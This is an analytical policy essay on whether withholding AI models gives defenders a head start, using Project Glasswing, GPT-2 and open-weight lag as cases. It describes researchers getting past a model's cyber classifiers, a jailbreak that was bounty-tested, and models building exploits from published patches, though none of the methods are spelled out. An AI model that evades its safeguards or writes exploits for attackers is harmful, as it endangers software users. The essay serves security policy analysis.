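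Outsiders replicated the model before OpenAI finished its staged release. On 22 August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had published its general method, so money and effort were the main obstacles.

When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Nobody could tell whether that was because the delay had helped or because the model was never very dangerous. Researchers built detectors during the nine-month delay, but the model had no flaw to patch, and people who might be fooled by fake text had nothing they could install to protect themselves.

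### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Defenders had a more definite job when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that day, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, that the company thought the software industry needed time to prepare for what the model could do. He thought the restriction was necessary.

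Anthropic called the scheme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

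The stated aim was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic had not trained a specialised hacking tool, and it attributed the model's strength in security to its general skill at reading and changing complicated code. Every large AI company was trying to improve that skill, so others were likely to reach the same point without meaning to. At launch, Anthropic estimated that this would take another company six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

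The group stayed small for eight weeks. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report from around the end of April that the White House had urged Anthropic not to broaden access, on national security grounds. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need tools this strong, so even 200 members were a tiny fraction of that number.

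### The same model with a filter

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards. It also released the same underlying model to Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted.

The most important safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation for signs of misuse. When a classifier detects a request related to hacking or certain other dangerous subjects, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is told. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company was deliberately cautious at launch, so some legitimate security work would also go to the weaker model. Anthropic said this switch happens in under 5% of sessions.

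From that day, Anthropic held back certain uses of a model rather than the model itself. The new arrangement depends on nobody finding a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thought that probably no model could be made fully resistant to jailbreaks.

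On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it wrote that its safeguards were ready. Anthropic may well have finished months of work that week, but outsiders had no published standard for judging when the safeguards became strong enough.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

The general release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were and including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check anyone's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers.

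The reason was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it. Anthropic argued that if such a narrow finding justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model.

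Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the claim is specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to check.

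On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, write that the administration had blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model over similar fears, and allowed it at the same time as it lifted the controls on Anthropic's models.

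For two weeks, the restriction applied to defenders as well as possible attackers, which made as little sense as a software embargo that keeps the flaw from the vendor. Partners probably still had the older Mythos Preview, since the order named only the two new models. But partners outside the United States waited longest for Mythos 5, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore their access.

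### How Anthropic reports the flaws it finds

Glasswing partners searched their own software. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to search open-source software, so someone had to report the findings to the maintainers. The deadlines in Anthropic's disclosure policy are close to the usual ones, but the policy also includes commitments designed for a model that can search continuously.

A security researcher should normally confirm a finding before a maintainer hears about it. The report should be labelled as AI-made and include a suggested patch where possible. Anthropic says it won't send a large number of findings to one project without first trying to agree on a rate that the maintainers can sustain. This limit doesn't apply to flaws that attackers are already using.

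If a maintainer doesn't answer within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. A maintainer who is making progress as the 90 days run out can get 14 more. After a patch is released, Anthropic waits 45 days before publishing the full technical details. It may shorten that wait if the details are already public or would help defenders stop an attack, and lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

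These rules leave outsiders with little to examine for months. Anthropic partly makes up for this with a public ledger containing a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company hasn't changed the text since adding the hash to the ledger. This check doesn't show whether the finding was a real flaw.

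### What maintainers had fixed by May and November

Anthropic published its first figures on 22 May, six and a half weeks after the launch, in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and on a dashboard. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's totals to the oss-security list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* and pointed out that "disclosed" meant reported to maintainers, not made public. The latest figures come from the dashboard's 2 November update (Anthropic, 2026).

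| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) | 6,009 (94.2% of those checked) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Reported without the outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
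| Patched | 97 (6% of those reported) | 629 (12% of those reported) |

The number of candidates is the least useful figure for judging security. In November, about three-quarters of them had gone to neither an outside firm for checking nor a maintainer. The confirmation rate may not hold for the unchecked candidates, because the firms worked on the more severe findings first. The rate also counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

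In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Several had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic also wrote that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only cover the 75 flaws already patched, out of 530 reported at those levels, so it leaves out the ones that take longer to fix.

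The first reason no longer applies. By late August, more than 90 days had passed since the last of the reports made by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches counted in November were for those first 1,596 reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Within 90 days, vendors fixed 85% of the flaws Project Zero reported. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic later found that some of its reports repeated others, and Project Zero writes mostly to large companies and used to send them a few reports a year. But those differences in counting can't explain the whole gap.

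Maintainers acknowledged the median report within about five hours, according to a study by the security firm Tuskira described in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. But only about one and a half fixes arrived each day, compared with twenty-five new reports. Tuskira sells help with this kind of backlog, and the article calls all 1,596 reports verified when 1,129 of them had not been checked. However, the ratio of new reports to fixes follows directly from Anthropic's own totals.

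The skipped checks also appear to conflict with the promise of human review. In May, Anthropic said it sent unchecked findings when maintainers asked for them. The November dashboard lists such requests as only one of the situations in which this happens. By then, 63% of all reports had gone out without the outside firms' check.

### Why the counts differ

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, counted 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger on 2 November, only 15 more than in early September. The dashboard's total for fixes that day was much higher, at 629.

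KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, compared the two figures, 629 and 217, and concluded that they measure different things. Maintainers have released fixes for 629 flaws, and 217 of these are also marked "fixed" in the ledger. The rest of the ledger supports this. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the ledger's 7,349 entries consist of 4,866 reported, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports, so about 400 patched flaws must still be listed as reported. The 45-day wait after a patch may explain some of these, since Anthropic names the project affected by a finding only when the finding's disclosure window closes.

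VulnCheck's tally also suggests that 217 is too low. Garrity searched public records for flaws credited to Anthropic and found 442 with a CVE number, which maintainers usually publish with a fix.

The duplicates are harder to interpret. The ledger had two in September and about 1,650 in November (Garrity's article gives both 1,654 and 1,670, but only 1,654 fits the breakdown). Garrity took the increase as proof of his earlier warning that the longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw. If he were right, this would be the largest measurement of rediscovery anyone has made.

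Neither the duplicates nor the withdrawn entries in Anthropic's ledger give the rate at which others rediscovered the bugs Claude found. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, which means Claude had found one bug twice, perhaps through two different crashes. Someone else's discovery could be among the 419 withdrawn entries, which include findings that repeated a known issue, but they also include findings that Anthropic retracted or only reworded.

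In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly to maintainers. In November it lowered the figure to 3,225, explaining that it had stopped counting reports that it had withdrawn or that duplicated its other findings. Overworked maintainers had apparently received well over a thousand reports of bugs that Anthropic had already told them about.

### The fixes nobody outside can count

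These figures cover only open-source software that Anthropic searched itself. By 22 May, its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws, mostly in their own products. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not report how many the partners had fixed. A company that fixes its own cloud service doesn't have to publish anything, and one that ships a fix in a regular update doesn't have to say how it found the flaw.

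Anthropic cites some indirect evidence that flaws are being fixed. For example, a release by Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Other AI tools may have contributed to both. Because the partners run much of the world's software, the Glasswing work that outsiders can't see may matter more than the work they can, but for now they have no way to check it.

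Mozilla is the clearest exception. It used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in a single version of its browser, Firefox 150, and fixed them all. It had found less than a tenth as many with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mozilla's 271 fixes were also nearly three times as many as Anthropic's reports to 281 open-source projects had produced by 22 May.

The model was the same in both cases, so the difference probably comes from who received the findings. Mozilla's paid staff looked for flaws in their own code, which they already knew, and could ship the fixes in an ordinary browser update. A volunteer who gets a report from Anthropic has to understand it, decide whether the flaw is real, write a fix and persuade distributions to ship it.

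Another of Anthropic's figures suggests that an organisation with people ready to make repairs gains more from a public model than a short-handed one gains from early access to the best model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Anthropic attributed the result to businesses fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. It did not say how severe the flaws were, so many may have been minor.

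### What the critics say

Schneier (2026) criticized Project Glasswing early, mostly over the evidence. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he welcomed the discoveries but found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of them, and he objected that Anthropic was asking everyone to trust it. He called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models.

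Anthropic had already answered part of this on 22 May, when it explained that publishing details would endanger users until patches were widely installed. That is the standard reason for an embargo, and the ledger at least lets people check the findings later. But that reason doesn't justify withholding how many flaws the partners had fixed, since a total wouldn't help attackers.

Schneier's claim about other models is too strong. Mythos Preview was the first to complete AISI's simulated attacks, and Mozilla found far more flaws with it than with its predecessor. As one of his readers commented, he could hardly be certain while the data he wanted were secret. But Anthropic made a milder version of his point in June, when it argued that several ordinary models could find every flaw in Amazon's report. Those flaws were simple, but many real attacks use simple flaws, and holding back Mythos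 Preview did not slow attackers who were content with a model that was already available, such as the PaperCut attackers, who used a cheap open-weight one.

Garrity's main complaint is that the results don't match the alarm at the launch. The 442 flaws he traced were about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and attackers are known to have used only two. That might mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that users patched them before anyone could attack, as the project intended. Many were published too recently for much evidence of attacks to have appeared. KIberblick also notes that the article ends by advertising VulnCheck's products.

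His point about the burden on maintainers is better supported, and the best evidence comes from curl. KIberblick recounts that in May, Daniel Stenberg's team spent hours on five findings that had been reported as confirmed, after which only one low-severity finding remained. On 6 November, Stenberg reported on a later, larger batch. According to VulnCheck, the team had rejected 19 of the 34 reports published by then, accepted six as low-severity flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine.

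Of the 25 assessed reports, 24% described a real flaw, far below the 94.2% average across hundreds of projects. One project's results don't disprove that average, particularly when the project has been searched as heavily as curl, and outside firms count as valid some bugs that a maintainer would not call vulnerabilities. Anthropic's scanner also found the high-severity flaw that led curl to hurry out a release in the autumn, so the reports were of some use to the team. But the maintainer has to do the work, and he can't use the 94.2% figure to predict how much of it will be wasted.

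The models also tend to overstate severity. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. This matters because overloaded teams use severity to decide what to read first. Anthropic acknowledges that some maintainers consider the ratings inflated.

Anthropic had not replied to Garrity's report when Infosecurity Magazine published its article. A month earlier, the company had said that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", after checking about 6,000 of more than 29,000. It responded to the bottleneck by launching the OSS Scanner on 8 October, a free service that lets maintainers request a scan of their project and sort through the results themselves. This is useful for projects with time to spare. Garrity objects that it hands the checking to the people Glasswing had promised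 to help. That objection is fair, although maintainers receive a scan only if they ask for one.

### How long the head start lasted

A rival model came close to Mythos Preview within about three weeks. On 30 April, AISI published its results for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10, and did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking exercises.

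AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference well. If the two models were equally good at the first test, chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The second simulation is better evidence that Mythos Preview was still ahead. On AISI's set of shorter tasks, the two models performed almost equally well. With a fixed limit on each model's computation, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time and GPT-5.5 solved five, then solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

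None of these tests directly measures the ability to find unknown software flaws, which was Glasswing's focus. The simulated networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to them. A model could do well there and still be worse at finding an unknown flaw in a browser. Even so, the results make Anthropic's launch estimate of six to 18 months look far too long. In June, Anthropic expected *many* companies to have such models within six to 12 months, and the arrival of one rival doesn't contradict that.

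OpenAI also had such a model, but it released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and gave versions with fewer safeguards only to vetted defenders. Still, after three weeks Anthropic could no longer decide alone how long the delay would last. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without safeguards, Anthropic's restraint would have given defenders a 23-day head start.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a few weeks might have been enough for defenders, and cite Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks as examples of those who used the time. That is plausible for such companies, but open-source projects needed longer. After six weeks, one in 16 of the flaws reported to them had a patch, and after seven months most of the reports were still unresolved. The 150 organisations that joined in June got access at most a week before Fable 5, the first general release, although its safeguards preserved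 their advantage in security work.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI held back less of its next flagship model. On 1 September 2026, it said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety rules. Two days later it began releasing Astra, first to a limited group of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users.

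The public version of OpenAI's Astra model refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI plans to give more defenders access, with looser safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak.

Anthropic had kept all of Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks before it offered a filtered model of the same class. OpenAI released a filtered version of Astra within days. It reserved some abilities for its testers and let customers use the model for everything else. This kind of delay costs the company much less than withholding the whole model, and it is easier to keep up for a long time. But the safeguards have to work from the first day, because a jailbreak could give any customer the reserved abilities.

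## Do AI capabilities meet the conditions that make embargoes work?

Early access to Claude Mythos Preview helped Mozilla repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox, but it did much less for volunteer projects, and the staged release of GPT-2 gave the public nothing to install. How much a delay helps depends on what defenders can do with it. The experience with software flaws suggests six conditions under which a delay helps defenders more than attackers:

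1. A specific fix exists, or someone can make one during the delay.
2. An identifiable party can make the fix and get it to the people at risk.
3. The fix keeps its value after the secret is out.
4. Others are slow to find the same thing.
5. Few people have to keep the secret.
6. The delay has a known end, so that people can plan around it and can't put the work off.

Ana's flaw in the image library comes close to meeting all six conditions. The maintainers had a patch ready by day 50, and a patched machine is safe no matter how many people know about the flaw. Before language models, other researchers rarely found such a flaw during a typical embargo. Only a few dozen people knew about it even by the end of the embargo, and all of them knew the publication date.

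### One flaw, or a tool that finds thousands

Ana's secret is a fact about one library. She can explain it to the maintainers in a page, and it is useless to attackers once every user has the patch. A model's ability to find flaws applies to almost any software, including programs that nobody has written yet, and no patch removes it. The most defenders can do is use it before attackers do. Each flaw they find needs its own report, patch and publication date, so holding back the model means running thousands of short embargoes during one long one.

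This changes what happens when the delay ends early. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a group of programs, and the maintainers can repair five a day. After four months they will have repaired about 600. If a rival then releases an equally good model without safeguards, attackers can immediately start looking for the other 400. If the rival had released its model after two months, the maintainers would still have repaired 300. By contrast, if an embargo on a single flaw breaks the day before the patch is ready, every user is exposed.

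In the same example, defenders who repair ten flaws a day for two months fix as many as those who repair five a day for four months. Defenders can speed up repairs by hiring people or automating tests, but they have very little control over when a rival appears.

Holding back a model also deprives people of more than keeping a flaw secret does. Hardly anyone loses by not hearing about Ana's flaw for 57 days, but a model that finds flaws can also write software, answer questions and help with research. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support managed access but list three drawbacks. It keeps useful products off the market, makes the company's claims hard to check, and divides organisations into those that have the best AI and those that don't. Unlike the finder of a flaw, a company that holds back a model loses sales every week, so it has a reason to end the delay before defenders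 are ready.

### The nearest thing to a patch

The table applies the first two conditions to three capabilities. The times are rough, especially for biology and fraud.

| Capability | Nearest thing to a patch | Who must install it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | A patch for each flaw | The vendor or maintainers make it, and each machine's owner installs it | About three months for one flaw at a well-staffed vendor and a typical company; never for some devices |
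| Helping to make biological weapons | Screening of DNA orders, vaccines, protective equipment, disease monitoring | DNA suppliers, drug companies, hospitals, governments | Months for a screening rule, a year or more for a vaccine |
| Impersonation for fraud | Checks that don't rely on a voice, a face or a writing style | Banks, employers, online platforms, the public | A day for one company's rule, years for a whole country |

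For software, the three months are the sum of Schoen's average of 52 days for a vendor to fix a flaw and Verizon's median of 43 days for a company to finish patching one. The sum is optimistic, because there are many flaws that companies never finish patching. It still suggests that an ordinary company could deal with one flaw during a four-month delay, though it may not be able to deal with thousands at once.

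Hospitals, utilities and ports take longer to respond. Ee and Kraprayoon call them "trailing-edge organizations", which spend too little on security, run old systems and can't match the salaries banks offer security specialists. Many have escaped serious attacks partly because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all. If AI makes attacks easy to carry out, they will lose that protection, and they are the organisations least able to respond in a few months.

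Biological weapons exploit weaknesses in the human body, which nobody can update remotely. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner lists measures that would make an attack harder to carry out or less deadly. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders. Governments could store protective equipment and watch for outbreaks. Drug companies could work on vaccines and antivirals that protect against many germs, and on factories that can expand production quickly. Toner says she isn't an expert and offers the list only as a sketch.

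No single party can carry out this list the way Mozilla can fix Firefox. Screening is probably the quickest item, but it works only if nearly every supplier does it. One DNA supplier that skips the checks could serve any attacker in the world, whereas an unpatched computer mostly endangers its owner. Screening rules can also lose political support. Toner's example comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked less than 15 months later.

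Vaccines take longer still. A Western country first approved a Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, even with enormous public spending. A year after that approval, roughly two-fifths of the world's people had not had a dose. Defenders also can't make a vaccine in advance against an unknown weapon, so a delay mostly lets them build the capacity to respond.

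Impersonation exploits people's habits. If a fraudster clones a director's voice and phones the accounts department to request an urgent payment, the weakness is the clerk's trust in a familiar voice. The company can remove most of the danger by requiring the clerk to ring the director back on a known number, a rule it could adopt in a day. But nobody can send that rule to every company and family the way Google sends an update to Chrome, and people forget rules when they are in a hurry.

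*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides defensive measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops the use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick staff into giving away access to company secrets. The company can hide its employees' contact details (avoidance), train them to recognise such emails and let only a few people open the most sensitive files (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief can't tell them apart (remedy).

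Refunding victims of fraud is another remedy. In June 2023 the British parliament told the country's payments regulator to make banks refund customers whom fraudsters had tricked into sending money, and the requirement took effect in October 2024. A refund doesn't prevent the fraud, but it moves the loss to the banks, which can change their systems for millions of customers at once. Disclosure deadlines similarly put pressure on software vendors, which can fix a flaw for many users at once.

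### Fixes that survive publicity

A published software patch helps attackers as well as users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. They gave it fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet shipped to users. It produced a working attack for each of six recent releases, using about $1,000 of computation per release. A victim who loaded a malicious page could lose any file on the computer, along with saved passwords.

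Rescorla objected to fixing rare flaws because the patch reveals them to attackers who would otherwise never have found them. Under a scheme like Project Glasswing, that objection could now apply to thousands of flaws at once. How much it matters still depends on how quickly users update. Firefox users mostly get updates automatically, but a hospital that receives several hundred patches in a season and can install only some of them may end up less safe than before.

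The defences against biological weapons and impersonation don't have this problem. An attacker gains nothing useful from learning about a stockpile of masks, and a fraudster who learns that a company calls its directors back to confirm their requests will probably try another company. Defenders can therefore prepare these measures in public, as they must anyway because so many people have to take part. They need only a period in which attackers can't yet use the model, not the secrecy that Ana's maintainers needed.

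### Why rivals arrive close together

Like the two teams that found Heartbleed, AI laboratories tend to search in the same places. They buy similar chips, read the same research, hire one another's staff and compete to make models better at programming, which also makes them better at finding software flaws.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that the latest models' cyber abilities follow long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. It cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The forecast was nearly right. If outsiders can predict roughly when models will reach a given level of ability, several companies are likely to reach it at about the same time.

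Mythos Preview may have been an exception. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index and found the model around seven months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI was ahead of the trend too, so Anthropic's lead was short. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on AISI's tests within about three weeks.

An example with invented numbers shows why one laboratory's success should make people expect others to succeed too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a capability is within the field's reach in a given half-year. If it is, each laboratory has a 50% chance of achieving it in that time, and if it isn't, each has a 2% chance. Before anyone has succeeded, each laboratory's overall chance is 26%. Once one has succeeded, the capability was almost certainly within reach, so the chance for each of the others rises to 48%. If there are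 five others, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them also succeeds in that half-year.

The calculation of how many days a software flaw stays secret was based on the assumption that adversaries discover flaws at a constant rate, regardless of what anyone else has done. That assumption doesn't fit AI, because the first success is a sign that the secret won't last.

Announcing the success probably further shortens the time competitors need to match it. Attackers usually don't know that a flaw is under embargo, but a company that restricts a model has to explain why, since its partners and customers will ask. Competitors learn from the explanation that the goal is achievable and roughly what kind of model achieves it, so they can invest in it with less risk.

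### Who has to keep the secret

A model is in one respect easier to protect than a software flaw, because organisations can use it without having a copy. Each Linux distribution that hears about a flaw learns the whole secret and could pass it on in a sentence. A Glasswing partner uses the model on computers that the developer or its cloud providers control. Anthropic could therefore add 150 organisations without giving any of them the means to publish the model, although a careless or dishonest partner could still misuse its access.

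That protection lasts only while the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, private. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began giving the weights to researchers who asked for them. Attackers might also steal weights. Even without the weights, a competitor can collect many of a model's answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. Ee and Kraprayoon consider distillation extremely hard to stop. Managed access reduces the number of people who can collect the answers, so it may delay some rivals as well as ordinary attackers.

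Secrecy is harder to arrange for biology because a model that can help someone make a weapon draws on knowledge that also helps researchers and students. Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of virology could hinder people trying to cure diseases. In 2024 they also described tools for making convincing synthetic media as already widely available, so it is too late to keep impersonation capabilities secret.

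### The deadline nobody sets

A restricted model stops giving defenders an advantage when someone publishes an equally capable model without effective safeguards, if not sooner. That is often an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. This lag therefore sets a deadline that nobody chooses or knows in advance.

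AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measures this lag by finding the older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and a model may get stuck in them for reasons unrelated to hacking.

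There are several other estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the institute's figures on general ability, and The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study of hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the most recent estimate, from 16 October.

| What was compared | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, per Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
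| General ability since January 2026, per Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking tasks, Lyptus Research, per The Decoder | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Hacking tasks and simulated attacks, per AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Index of cybersecurity tests, per Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose from three months to four. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, estimates that the gap has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 appeared in January 2025. It also warns that such comparisons test every model in the same simple set-up, without the programming tools the models learned to use in training. An attacker would use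 those tools, and AISI likewise thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do.

AISI also warns that its figures cover only cyber ability and shouldn't be used to infer how far open models lag in biology or other areas. It adds that the figures don't predict how soon an open model would reproduce a jump like that of Mythos Preview.

The evidence since July conflicts on that last point. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with similar abilities "have now arrived" in the hands of attackers. The main result, reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), comes from a test that uses flaws in part of the Chrome browser.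 GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily produce. On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had failed every time.

Barry's estimate implies a longer wait. If GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the best closed models, it was about as good as those of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the ordinary trend and open models keep trailing that trend by six or seven months, an open model would not match it across all the tests until around May or June 2027.

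Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3 and benefits when people worry about open models. But its result concerns building exploits, the ability that worried defenders most, and the Firefox experiment by Ament and colleagues confirms that GLM-5.3 can build them against real software. The delay for that ability probably lasted about four months. It may last longer for some of Mythos Preview's other abilities.

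Some commentators concluded even earlier, and prematurely, that the delay was over. In June, Uren (2026) argued that advances in open models had made the debate over access to Mythos moot. He agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, yet still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Even a gap of a few months matters to defenders who still have work to do.

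Project Zero could extend a vendor's disclosure deadline by 14 days, but nobody can postpone the end of the lag. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or repair its safeguards. Defenders also don't know when the lag will end, so they can't plan around the date, and a manager who would rather spend the money elsewhere can assume the danger is still far off. The developer of a closed model could announce a release date for its own model, but a rival might release one first.

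Capabilities also keep spreading after they reach open-weight models. The largest of these models need expensive computers, which anyone can rent. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best AI within about a year of its release. After that, even someone who can't or won't rent a computer can use the capability in private.

### What a delay can do without a patch

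In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more, and compared it with publishing software flaws. Security researchers have good reasons to favour publishing flaws, because attackers may find a flaw anyway, many people can help with the fix, and a patch is easy to copy. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against applying that conclusion to their own field, because a good defence against a dangerous AI method may not exist or may be very hard to spread, particularly if the weakness is in society rather than in a program.

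They were arguing against automatic openness, but their reasoning also implies that delay can achieve only so much. If defenders can fix nothing in the meantime, holding a capability back for four months only makes the attacks start four months later. That still helps somewhat, since it spares people who would have been victims in those months. But it prevents far less harm than an embargo that ends with most machines patched, because many of the attacks then never happen.

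Toner thinks defenders can do useful work even without a patch. She calls the time before a capability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer, in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She argues against nonproliferation, her term for trying to indefinitely keep dangerous AI from spreading. Her reason is that a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper to reproduce every year. Governments can plausibly keep track of the most advanced models at any moment, however, because these need enormous computing centres.

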